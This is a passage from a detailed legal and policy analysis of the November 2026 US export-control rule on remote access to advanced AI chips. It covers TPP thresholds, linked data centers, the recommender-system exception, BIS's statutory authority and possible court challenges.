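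However, the policy statement is weaker evidence of what a supplier knew than BIS's guidance on Chinese chips. In that guidance, BIS warned of a "high probability" that making the chips had required a license, which Hughes Hubbard called the first presumption of its kind. BIS made no such claim about Chinese AI models. It said only that training "has the potential to enable" military uses, so a supplier who reads the statement learns that a customer's model could serve military intelligence, not that it probably will. A supplier's refusal to ask where the customer is headquartered doesn't show that such use is probable either.

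The high-probability standard has played a part in at least one later case. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a BIS settlement that depended on what the exporter had reason to know, and says the May 2025 guidance was among the documents that foreshadowed this approach. That does not make the policy statement the basis of the case. BIS would charge a breach of the regulations and use the statement only as evidence of notice, so a short public account may not show whether the statement contributed to a particular case.

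### Penalties without a violation

BIS also warned that it may put foreign parties on the Entity List for acting against US national security and foreign policy interests, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". Its example was training a model for a covered company when the model "could support" weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That is a much lower bar than proving that the party knew the model would serve those ends. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) points out this risk to companies that haven't formally broken the end-use rules.

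Being added to the Entity List could be worse than a fine for a cloud provider in Johor. Its existing servers would keep running, but its suppliers would need a license to send it more chips, and usually replacement parts and other American products too. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* compares the threat to a "secondary sanction", in which a government penalizes foreigners for dealings outside its jurisdiction. An American cloud company doesn't face this threat, because the Entity List is for foreign parties.

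The threat gives BIS some leverage over a provider that trains a shopping chatbot, because the same model might also be useful to military intelligence. But BIS didn't explain how it would decide which models "could support" such uses, or say that it would list every company that trained one. Chinese companies kept making large deals after the warning, including Tencent's in Japan seven months later and ByteDance's planned expansion in Malaysia.

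## What does the November 2026 rule on remote access require?

Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a license to send advanced chips to a data center outside the United States if it knows that the data center gives covered companies access to more than a fixed amount of computing power. BIS's May 2025 warning applied only when the customer's model would serve weapons programs or military intelligence. The new rule drops that condition and extends to inference as well as training. In the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS says it wants to limit computing power that Chinese companies could use for "training or running" advanced models. A supplier can therefore need a license to send advanced chips to a data center that only runs a finished Chinese chatbot for shoppers in Bangkok.

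BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November, describing it as a way to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centers in third countries. The rule appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 19 November and took effect that day. Because it is an interim final rule, its requirements came into force before the comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Some press reports gave the wrong effective date. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) said the rule "takes effect in 90 days", probably because data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license.

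The provision on renting is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. BIS also added a license requirement for shipments to five countries and tightened the rules for factories that make chips designed by other companies. The factory rules have little to do with renting.

### Which chips, data centers and customers are covered

Section 744.24 applies to the chips and servers in classifications 3A090 and 4A090, except for high-bandwidth memory sold on its own. It also applies to products that BIS lists mainly for another reason, such as encryption, but that perform like advanced chips, and to related software and technology. A foreign-made machine containing these chips normally isn't subject to the EAR if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, but Morrison Foerster notes that companies can't rely on this allowance if they know of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply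 chain.

The rule applies to data centers in any foreign country, including Malaysia, as well as Norway and Japan, where ByteDance and Tencent have rented Nvidia chips. WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for data centers operated by American companies, so Oracle's servers in Johor need a license on the same terms as a local competitor's.

Access can be direct or through an intermediary. If a Singapore reseller rents 1,000 H100s and resells the access to a developer in Hangzhou, the developer's use still counts. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS also counts some customers with no Chinese owner if they train or supply models for Chinese companies.

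A supplier needs a license only if it knows all this, and knowledge still includes being aware of a high probability that it is true. BIS now expects suppliers to get information about how the data center checks its customers, and it presumes knowledge if the data center won't provide enough.

### How BIS counts to 12 million

A license becomes necessary once covered companies have access to more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP. BIS rates the computing power of each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), for which National Law Review gives the formula:

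TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs a model. BIS counts it as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so without the last factor a chip's score would depend on which speed its maker quoted. An H100 can do at most about 989.5 trillion 8-bit multiply-accumulates a second, so its TPP is

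2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832.

Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. A customer with 757 H100s has access to 11,984,824, just under the threshold, and one more chip brings the total to 12,000,656. National Law Review worked out the numbers for other hardware too:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units that exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
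| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The large rentals that journalists have reported are all well above the threshold, assuming that each deal involves one data center or a linked group of them. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway total 72 million TPP, six times the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 in Japan are 45 times the threshold, and the 36,000 that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia are 108 times.

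The threshold is also low by BIS's earlier standards. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a license, more than twice the threshold. Running 757 H100s takes only about 1.1 megawatts, compared with the 10 megawatts at which BIS told suppliers in May 2025 to look more closely.

It isn't entirely clear whether an operator must add together the access of all covered companies or count each company separately. Suppose ten Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same building. Together they have access to 15.8 million TPP, but each has only 1.6 million. WilmerHale describes the threshold as counting the access that covered "companies" receive, which suggests adding the ten together, but a second article in National Law Review refers to access for "a company". An operator that wants to be safe would use the total.

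### What a developer can do below the threshold

A developer can do quite a lot with 757 H100s. DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest openly available models when it came out in December 2024, reportedly took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips but the same TPP. On 757 comparable chips, the same training would take

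2,800,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 3,700 hours,

or about five months. That leaves out the experiments that come before a final training run, and it assumes that the developer can use the smaller cluster as efficiently as DeepSeek used its own.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't limit how long a customer can keep the chips. A developer that rents 757 H100s for a year stays under the threshold and gets about 6.6 million chip-hours. One that rents 2,000 for a week exceeds it but gets only 336,000 chip-hours, about a twentieth as much.

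TPP also leaves out memory. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so the 200-gigabyte model from the earlier example fits on two H200s but needs three H100s. A company that mainly wants to run finished models can get more out of the same TPP by choosing chips with more memory. In theory, even the popular service described earlier, with a hundred million answers a day, would need only about 600 chips, which is fewer than 757, although in practice it would need more than 600.

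BIS says the rule keeps data centers from providing enough computing power to train or run advanced models. That overstates the rule's effect if a model like DeepSeek-V3 counts as advanced, but the threshold does make much larger projects impractical on a single cluster. A training run ten times the size of DeepSeek-V3's would take more than four years on 757 H100s, by which time the model would be badly out of date.

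### Linked data centers and separate providers

BIS adds up a customer's access across "linked data centers", so an operator can't get under the threshold just by spreading the customer's chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link between the facilities is enough. If an operator gives a Chinese developer 300 H100s at each of three linked sites, the total is 900 chips and 14.2 million TPP, so the threshold applies.

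If the three sites aren't linked, each provides only 4.7 million TPP and none exceeds the threshold. Renting from separate providers also seems to avoid exceeding it. BIS set the threshold for a data center or a linked group, and the law firms' descriptions don't suggest that anyone must add up what one customer rents from unrelated providers. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated companies and have 3,500 in total, more than four times what a single data center could provide without exceeding the threshold.

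How useful this would be depends on the work. A single large training run across five providers would probably be slow because the chips would be far apart. The developer might also have to connect the sites so closely that BIS could call them linked. But answering users' questions is easy to divide up. Developers can also test different model designs on separate clusters, or generate trial answers for reinforcement learning in one place and use them to adjust the model in another.

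BIS can respond without rewriting the rule by informing a company, individually or through an amendment to the EAR, that particular shipments need a license because of an unacceptable risk that the chips will be put to a restricted data center use. Such a notice could address a group of providers that BIS suspects of working together. But BIS would first have to notice the pattern, and each provider might know only about its own 700 chips.

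### What happens when an operator finds a Chinese customer later

Suppose an operator in Johor bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve Malaysian banks. In March 2027, it agrees to rent 900 of them to a developer in Hangzhou without moving any of the chips.

The operator still needs a license. BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer. WilmerHale notes that this applies to whoever has the chips, even a company that had no part in importing them. Morrison Foerster reads the provision the same way. If the operator replaced the bank customers with a Thai company that had no Chinese connections, this section wouldn't require a license.

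Suppliers that ship chips without a license on or after 19 November 2026 must tell the recipient that later switching the chips to a restricted use will require BIS's permission. This notice will make it harder for a recipient in Johor, for example, to claim that it didn't know about the requirement.

This approach lets BIS require a license when the use of chips changes. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity wasn't itself subject to the EAR, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Lawyers question whether BIS can now require a license without a new statute.

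### Licenses and the exception for recommender systems

Section 744.24 allows no license exceptions, which are standing permissions to make some controlled shipments without applying. BIS reviews applications under the section case by case, whereas A&O Shearman describes a presumption of denial for most advanced-chip transactions involving China and the other embargoed destinations. A Chinese group may therefore have a better chance of renting 1,000 B200s from a Malaysian cloud company than of buying the same chips for its own Malaysian subsidiary. BIS could still refuse the rental, because case-by-case review gives officials a lot of discretion, and operators will have little basis for planning until BIS has decided some cases.

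The rule does not require a license for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose the next video on a social media feed or suggest products in an online shop. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. According to the definition quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the exception covers only systems designed and used solely to "rank, filter, or suggest" commercial products, services or content, based on things like a user's past behavior. The exporter or other party making the transaction must also report the arrangement to BIS.

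ByteDance could benefit more than most companies, because recommending short videos is central to its business. A system that ranks existing videos by what each viewer has watched would qualify, but one that writes a new caption for each viewer wouldn't, because BIS excludes systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software. A language model used to judge which videos a viewer might like will be harder to classify. It may only be producing a ranking, but it is difficult to argue that a model able to write essays was designed exclusively for ranking.

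The exception may also be hard to apply to a site with mixed uses. Suppose ByteDance uses 5,000 H100s at one site to rank videos and 500 to run a chatbot. Holland & Knight describes the exception as covering computing power provided exclusively for recommender systems, so presumably only the chatbot's 500 chips would count, which is below the threshold. WilmerHale describes it as applying when a data center provides computing power only for such a system, so the site might lose the exception, in which case all 5,500 chips would count. The exception also depends on what the customer does with the chips from day to day, which an operator may not be able to see.

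### Ninety days for existing providers

Data centers that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies before 19 November 2026 must obtain a license within 90 days if they want to continue, which means by 17 February 2027, counting from the effective date. If they miss the deadline, they "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on the way on 19 November could proceed under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

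BIS's wording requires data centers to "obtain" a license within the 90 days, although A&O Shearman calls that period an application window. An operator that applies in December and still has no answer in late February could therefore be out of compliance, even if it did everything it could.

BIS didn't define "significant" for this purpose. WilmerHale and A&O Shearman think it probably refers to the 12 million threshold, and BIS uses similar language when it summarizes the main license requirement. On that reading, an operator that already rents 500 H100s to a Chinese start-up can continue without a license. But a cautious operator may want confirmation, because it could lose future supplies if that reading is wrong.

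WilmerHale also points out that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition these licenses would lift. If an operator has served the same Hangzhou developer from the same servers since 2025 and changes nothing, it isn't exporting chips or putting them to a new use. The threat may still work because data centers regularly need new chips, though an operator that isn't planning to expand has less to lose, at least until its servers become obsolete.

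### The older test: more than half of a data center

The over-half test comes from how BIS reads the headquarters test for chips "for" a covered company. BIS introduced the headquarters test on 17 November 2023, in § 744.23(a)(3), according to its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In the preamble to the remote access rule, BIS says that a chip is "for" such a company in at least two situations: when the company bought the chip, directly or indirectly, and when it is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data center. BIS defines such a user as one that uses more than 50 percent of the total computing power.

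BIS tells companies that have broken this requirement to report themselves, although Morrison Foerster calls its claims about past rentals contestable.

The over-half test depends on the customer's share of the data center, and the 12 million threshold depends on the amount of computing power. As a result, either can apply without the other:

| Rental to one Chinese developer | Share of the data center | Aggregate TPP | More than half? | More than 12 million? |
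|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 H100s | 60% | 9.5 million | Yes | No |
| 4,900 of 10,000 H100s | 49% | 77.6 million | No | Yes |
| 6,000 of 10,000 H100s | 60% | 95.0 million | Yes | Yes |
| 700 of 5,000 H100s | 14% | 11.1 million | No | No |

In a data center with about 1,500 H100s, a Chinese customer will reach the over-half test and the 12 million threshold at nearly the same point, about 750 chips. It will reach the over-half test first in a smaller data center and the 12 million threshold first in a larger one.

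The new rule makes Nvidia's advice to cloud companies, to sell at least 51 percent of their capacity to non-Chinese customers, look out of date. Following that advice keeps any one Chinese company below half of the capacity. But a data center with 10,000 H100s that sells the other 49 percent to Chinese companies provides more than six times the rule's threshold. A 49 percent share exceeds the threshold in any data center with more than about 1,550 H100s.

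The over-half test can also miss a data center that serves only Chinese companies. BIS uses the singular, "an entity of concern," for the exclusive or primary user. If four unrelated Chinese developers each use a quarter of a building, none uses more than half. BIS might argue that it can add their shares together, but its wording doesn't clearly support that. If the building has more than a few hundred B200s, the 12 million threshold probably applies anyway.

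The exception for recommender systems may not apply to the over-half test, because BIS put the exception in § 744.24. If ByteDance uses 60 percent of a data center only to rank videos, a supplier that wants to send more chips there still has to consider § 744.23. It would be odd for BIS to treat the same activity as harmless under one section and restrict it under another, so companies could usefully raise this in their comments.

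### A separate requirement for five countries

Under § 742.6, BIS also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of these countries. The requirement doesn't depend on who uses the chips or how many there are. For example, sending a Malaysian university one server with eight H100s for cancer research requires a license, even if nobody from China ever logs in.

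BIS gave the risk of diversion as its reason. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Advisor. The United Arab Emirates has a separate license requirement with its own exception for preapproved companies. A&O Shearman says BIS reviews applications for the Emirates with a presumption of approval.

Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need the five-country license, as long as the exporter sends BIS monthly reports detailing the products. This gives American cloud companies an advantage. For example, Oracle can receive 5,000 H100s in Johor without this license, while a Malaysian-owned competitor there has to apply for one.

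But the exclusion doesn't apply to § 744.24. If Oracle rents 1,000 of those chips to ByteDance, the total is 15.8 million TPP, and Oracle needs a license for that use like anyone else. If it rents ByteDance 700 chips in a data center of 5,000, the total is below the threshold and the share is far below half, so neither test would require a license.

For operators without an American parent, the five-country requirement could restrict rentals too small for § 744.24 to cover. If BIS adds a condition against use by Chinese companies, as it usually did in licenses for the Middle East, an operator in Malaysia couldn't rent even 20 of the new chips to a Chinese start-up.

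In Norway and Japan, which aren't on the list, an operator that stays below both tests can receive the same chips without a license. Chips that reached Malaysia without a license before November 2026 also carry no such condition, though § 744.24 applies if the operator puts enough of them to restricted use.

### Data centers inside the United States

Section 744.24 covers data centers at "any destination worldwide" outside the United States. According to National Law Review, the license requirement applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in an American data center. BIS's explanatory note refers to the "foreign data center", and Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the control as applying to operators at non-US data centers.

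An operator in Johor needs a license to give a Hangzhou developer access to 758 H100s, but under this rule an operator in Virginia can give the same developer access to 10,000 without one.

How the rule applies is less clear for a company with data centers in both places. Suppose an American cloud company gives a Chinese customer remote access to 5,000 H100s in Virginia and 500 in Johor, and links the two sites so that they share workloads. The 500 chips in Johor are below the threshold on their own. If BIS also counts the linked chips in Virginia, the total is 87 million TPP, and the company might need a license to send the next server to Johor. The company could avoid this uncertainty by keeping the customer's work at the two sites separate, or by moving all of it to Virginia.

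## Does the Commerce Department have legal power over rented computing?

BIS can require a license before a supplier sends an advanced chip to Malaysia. Its power over how the Malaysian owner later rents out that chip is less certain. In 2009 BIS told a cloud company that providing computing power fell outside the EAR, and it later supported a bill that would give it express authority over remote access. Congress hadn't passed that bill when BIS issued the remote access rule.

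### BIS's advice to cloud companies

In October 2008 a company whose customers ran programs on its computers over the internet asked BIS how the EAR applied to this service. The company couldn't see what the programs did. BIS (2009) answered on 13 January 2009 that the service wasn't subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

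Most of BIS's other answers followed from that one. A provider that sends controlled software, or an unpublished manual for using the system, to a customer does export the software or the technology in the manual. But if a foreign customer downloads the results of a computation, the provider isn't the exporter, because the customer is the one who benefits from sending them. The provider also doesn't have to ask about its customers' nationality.

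BIS did leave one control on the service itself. A US person needs a license to provide computing power if they know it will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. The control covers what US persons do, so it can apply even when nobody ships anything. The May 2025 policy statement relied on a later version of this control.

Two more opinions followed. The first, which BIS lists under 11 January 2011, dealt with foreigners on a cloud provider's technical staff. The second, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts*, dated 13 November 2014, dealt with online shops where customers use software on the shop's server instead of downloading it. BIS decided that the shop exports no software, because the foreign user only sends data to the server and gets processed data back. It added that there might still be an export of technology.

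DeButts (2014), a lawyer, wrote that the third opinion completed the explanation of how providers could lawfully serve customers abroad without export licenses. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) was less satisfied with the first two opinions because they covered few situations and left users with the burden of compliance.

The opinions may protect today's data centers less than they appear to. BIS limited the 2009 opinion to the facts in the company's letter, which described a shared pool of machines doing work the company couldn't see. An operator that reserves 36,000 chips for ByteDance knows who its customer is and probably which racks it is using. BIS was also advising the companies that provide computing power, not the supplier that sells them the servers.

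### The argument that BIS is regulating chips

BIS calls the remote access rule "a logical extension of existing controls" on sending advanced chips to covered companies.

ECRA's wording supports BIS on several points. The statute applies to foreigners as well as Americans, and it lets BIS restrict items based on their end use. It also defines an in-country transfer as a change in the "end-use or end user" of an item, so the idea that a transfer can happen without anything moving comes from Congress.

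On this view, BIS is licensing the server and attaching a condition on its use, as it has done with other equipment for decades. A seller may need a license for a machine tool because the buyer will use it to make missile parts. Cutting metal in a foreign factory isn't an export, but BIS can still control the sale of the machine. Similarly, ECRA doesn't require BIS to ignore a data center's customers when it decides whether the data center should get another 1,000 B200s.

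The 2009 opinion itself contains support for this, because BIS was already restricting remote access through conditions on hardware. At the time, an exception called APP let companies ship certain computers without a license if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria didn't use them, in person or remotely. The cloud company asked whether that condition applied to its service. BIS said it would still apply to any computer shipped under APP, even if the owner used the computer to provide a service the EAR didn't cover.

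BIS then said the restriction didn't apply where a customer might be using many systems at once and nobody could tell which. The cloud industry could cite this exception in reply, but it was made to accommodate the technology of 2009 and would be hard to invoke for a rental of identified racks.

### The argument that BIS is licensing a service

The law firm WilmerHale says the rule "appears to assert an expansion" of BIS's authority, since it covers foreign companies' provision of computing power as well as chip exports. The firm says it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose all of the rule.

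The objection starts from ECRA's definition of an item as a commodity, software or technology, since computing power is none of these. A separate clause on the activities of US persons gives the President some power over services, but it covers only nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, certain foreign nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. The clause doesn't cover a Malaysian company that rents servers for a shopping chatbot, because the company isn't a US person and the chatbot isn't on the list. A challenger would say that Congress considered how far to control services and chose to go no further than this clause. BIS could answer that the clause is for services that may involve no American item at all, so a court can infer little from it about services that run on American chips.

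It's also debatable whether a new customer means a new end use. Suppose the operator in Johor rents 900 H100s to a Malaysian bank, which uses them to run a language model. The bank leaves, and a developer in Hangzhou rents the same chips to run a different one. The end user arguably hasn't changed, because the EAR define an end user as someone who receives and uses the item, and the developer hasn't received the chips. The chips are also doing the same kind of work as before, and the main difference is where the customer has its headquarters.

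BIS could reasonably reply that the customer's identity is part of the end use. The EAR define end use by how the recipient intends to use the goods. The recipient of these servers is the operator, which uses them to sell computing power, and selling to a bank in Kuala Lumpur is a different business from selling to a developer in Hangzhou. This reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "use" somewhat, but ECRA doesn't define the word, and a court might well accept it.

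BIS's legal power is weakest over existing rentals that continue after the 90-day deadline, because they involve no new export, reexport or transfer. It's hard to find anything in ECRA that lets BIS forbid them.

| Situation | Event under ECRA | How strong is BIS's case? |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier sends new servers to a data center in Johor that serves Chinese developers | Export or reexport | Strong |
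| The data center replaces a bank with a Chinese developer | In-country transfer, if the new customer is a new end use | Arguable |
| The data center keeps serving a Chinese developer from the same servers | None that is apparent | Weak, except as a ground for refusing future shipments |
| An operator in Virginia rents chips to a Chinese developer | None, since the chips stay in the country | Very weak, and the rule doesn't claim this power |

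These differences matter less in practice than they appear to in the table, because an operator that ignores BIS about its existing customers may lose its supply of chips even if it wins the legal argument.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of this uncertainty. The House passed it as H.R. 2683 on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The bill would extend ECRA, which covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, to remote access. Broadly, remote access would mean a foreign person using a controlled item over a network from a different location.

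The bill doesn't itself prohibit any rentals. BIS would still have to write license requirements, and it could do so only where it determined that the use of the equipment could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). That condition might exclude some harmless uses that the present rule covers, since the rule's threshold counts computing power regardless of use, except for recommender systems. But "could pose" is a lenient standard, and BIS already believes that large amounts of computing power meet it.

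In other respects the bill would give BIS much more power than it claims now. BIS could require a license for the unchanged rental in Johor without having to find that a transfer had taken place. It could probably also require a license for a rental in Virginia, because a developer in Hangzhou can have remote access to a chip that has never left the United States.

BIS's support for the bill complicates its defense of the rule. According to WilmerHale, BIS advocated for the bill apparently because it thought it needed a change in the statute, and Congress described the bill as expanding ECRA. A challenger would ask why BIS wanted the amendment if ECRA already covered remote access. BIS could answer that it wanted power over data centers inside the United States, or wanted to avoid this kind of lawsuit. Courts also tend to give little weight to bills that haven't passed, because Congress can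 fail to act for many reasons. The history probably hurts BIS most on the parts of the rule where it can't point to a shipment.

The bill hadn't become law by mid-November 2026. Unpassed bills lapse at the end of a Congress, and the next one convenes on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If the bill lapses, sponsors would have to reintroduce it and the House would have to vote on it again.

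Congress may first address rented computing through the annual defense bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to that bill. As introduced, the act would have made the Commerce Department notify Congress before approving certain chip sales to China. The newer version includes provisions to keep Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe it in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* as a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips and on remote access to them, while Eastland reports that the sales ban would last at least 18 months.

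If the defense bill passes with those provisions, companies will have little reason to dispute BIS's authority over the chips the provisions cover. Eastland says the sales ban applies to Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips. If the remote-access provisions use the same cutoff, BIS would still rely on its November rule to restrict rentals of H100s and H200s, which are a generation older. A ban on remote access overseas also wouldn't clearly give BIS power over rentals in Virginia, whereas the Remote Access Security Act probably would.

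### Did the 2023 rule already cover large rentals?

None of these bills would settle whether companies broke the law between November 2023 and November 2026. BIS reads the headquarters test to mean that suppliers needed a license if a covered company was the main remote user of the data center. Suppliers that shipped without one "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure", in language quoted by WilmerHale.

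Suppose that in March 2024 a supplier sent 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian operator, knowing that a developer in Hangzhou had reserved 600 of them. The 2023 regulation required a license for chips that were "for" a company headquartered in China. The supplier concluded that these chips were for the operator, because the operator would own them, they would stay in Malaysia, and BIS had said in 2009 that renting out computing power wasn't subject to the EAR.

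BIS's best answer is that the 2009 opinion addressed a different question. The supplier was shipping servers, which are plainly subject to the EAR, rather than renting out computing power, and the only issue was whom the servers were for. If someone builds a data center entirely for ByteDance, it is reasonable to say that the chips inside are for ByteDance. A supplier that read "for" to mean only "owned by" was choosing the reading that suited it, and could have asked BIS for advice.

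Quite a lot of evidence supports the other side. When BIS issued the rule in October 2023, it also asked the public how it might deal with Chinese companies that use infrastructure as a service, which suggests that it hadn't yet done so. The narrow warning in the May 2025 policy statement suggests the same. BIS's announcement of the new rule doesn't help its case either, because BIS said it was "further aligning" its treatment of remote access with its controls on physical shipments. BIS might reply that this refers to rentals of less than half of a data center, which the 2023 rule wouldn't have covered on either reading.

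Suppliers in 2024 didn't have BIS's 50 percent figure, and they had to decide at the time of shipment whom the chips were for. If the Hangzhou developer had reserved 400 of the 1,000 chips in March and took another 200 in September, it's not clear that the chips were "for" the developer when they were sold.

Lawyers outside the government seem to have thought large rentals were at least arguably legal. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to a "remote access gap" in the earlier controls. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a gap that "allowed foreign users to access computing power", and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the older rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. These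 firms advise companies BIS might pursue, and they were summarizing the new rule rather than analyzing the old one in depth. But if specialists could read the old regulation this way in late 2026, it's hard to argue that its meaning was obvious in 2024.

That matters because the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires fair notice, which means an agency can't punish someone for breaking a rule whose meaning they couldn't reasonably have known. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court considered a $25,000 fine on a company that had distilled used solvent in a way the Environmental Protection Agency said its regulations prohibited. The court accepted the agency's interpretation but threw out the fine because the company couldn't have identified that interpretation beforehand with "ascertainable certainty".

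A case about rented chips could easily end the same way, with a court upholding BIS's reading of "for" but refusing to penalize a supplier that shipped before BIS announced it. The defense would be much weaker for a supplier that designed a cluster for one Chinese customer, or that had emails from its lawyers warning that a license might be necessary. It would fail for shipments since November 2026.

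### Whether to confess

BIS's invitation puts companies in a difficult position. BIS generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so it would have until late 2028 to pursue a shipment made in late 2023. The maximum penalty is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, whichever is greater, so a $100 million order of servers could bring a penalty of up to $200 million. BIS treats voluntary disclosure as a reason to reduce a penalty, often by a lot.

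A disclosure may look like an admission that BIS is right about the 2023 rule. A company can report the facts while denying that they amount to a violation, but it still gives BIS the names of its customers and the size of each rental. A supplier with a strong fair-notice defense might prefer to wait.

Waiting also carries legal risk, because the EAR prohibit people from selling, servicing or using an item they know was exported in violation of the rules. An engineer who replaces a failed processor in Johor could therefore commit a new violation if the original shipment was unlawful and the engineer's employer knows it. Before November 2026 the employer could say it didn't know. It now has notice of BIS's position, though BIS isn't necessarily right. Companies can ask BIS for permission to keep servicing such equipment, but they have to tell BIS about the shipment to do so.

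### Who could take BIS to court

Companies usually challenge federal regulations under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down rules that are arbitrary, exceed the agency's authority or were issued without the required public comment. ECRA exempts BIS from most of that act, including the parts on public comment and judicial review. BIS could therefore put the remote access rule into effect before asking for comments, and a company can't win simply by showing that 12 million TPP is a badly chosen number.

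Challengers can still claim that BIS has gone beyond its statute altogether, but such claims are hard to win. In 2020, BIS put Changji Esquel Textile, a Chinese yarn maker, on the Entity List over alleged forced labor in Xinjiang. The company argued that ECRA didn't allow listings on human-rights grounds. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. Because the usual kind of review wasn't available, the company had to show that BIS had violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute, and the court didn't think it was likely to do so.

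A challenge to the remote access rule would face the same problem. ECRA doesn't mention rented computing, so it doesn't clearly prohibit BIS from regulating it. The best arguments against the rule, such as BIS's support for the bill and the rule's odd reading of "end use", tend to show that the statute is unclear, which favors BIS under this standard.

In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. BIS could argue that the decision doesn't govern a case under ECRA because the Court based it on the Administrative Procedure Act.

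Several kinds of company have something to complain about, and each has reasons to hesitate:

- **Chip suppliers and American cloud companies** have the clearest right to sue, because the rule restricts what they can sell. But they need licenses from BIS constantly, and Nvidia and Oracle also have a lot of other business with the federal government.
- **Foreign data centers** are the ones with the best argument, since they may need permission for a rental that takes place entirely within their own country. A US court would probably hear a Malaysian operator that could lose its supply of chips. A foreign company without property or operations in the United States may not be able to rely on the due process guarantee, however, which would rule out fair notice.
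- **Chinese customers** such as ByteDance lose computing power they have paid for or planned on. They would have to explain to an American judge why they need it, and answer the other side's questions about their business.

It's unclear whether anyone has sued over the rule yet.

A company that waits for BIS to bring a case against it can make the same arguments in its defense, from a stronger position. In a criminal case, the government has to prove a willful violation to a jury, and the judge has to decide what the law means before anyone can be convicted. Civil cases begin in front of an administrative law judge, and the official who runs BIS makes the agency's final decision. The company risks a large penalty throughout, which is a good reason to settle, and other companies wouldn't learn from a settlement whether BIS was right.

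### The letter to Anthropic

BIS can also control a remote service without issuing a rule. ECRA lets BIS tell a company by individual notice that it needs a license, and the remote access rule includes a similar power for data centers. In June 2026, a letter from BIS led Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, to suspend foreign access to its models. BIS didn't publish the letter, so outsiders can't check its legal basis.

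The legal basis isn't obvious. A user abroad who types a question into a model on an American server is much like the customers in BIS's 2014 opinion. They use the software where it is and receive processed data, so by BIS's reasoning Anthropic isn't exporting the model. BIS did say in that opinion that there could be an export of technology, and a model might produce controlled technical information, such as instructions for a step in chip manufacturing. BIS also restricts US persons from knowingly supporting foreign weapons programs or military intelligence. Neither theory has much bearing on ordinary uses, such as helping a novelist in France with a plot.

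Anthropic's compliance doesn't show that BIS had the power it used. A company that gets a letter has to weigh what it would lose by complying against the risk of penalties and a long dispute with its regulator, and it may comply even if its lawyers think the letter is wrong. A data center operator that gets a letter about a Chinese customer faces the same choice. Some operators may drop a Chinese customer without getting a letter, as Oracle's reported cancellation of its Tencent contract suggests.

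## Do the rules reach firms that train or run models for Chinese companies?

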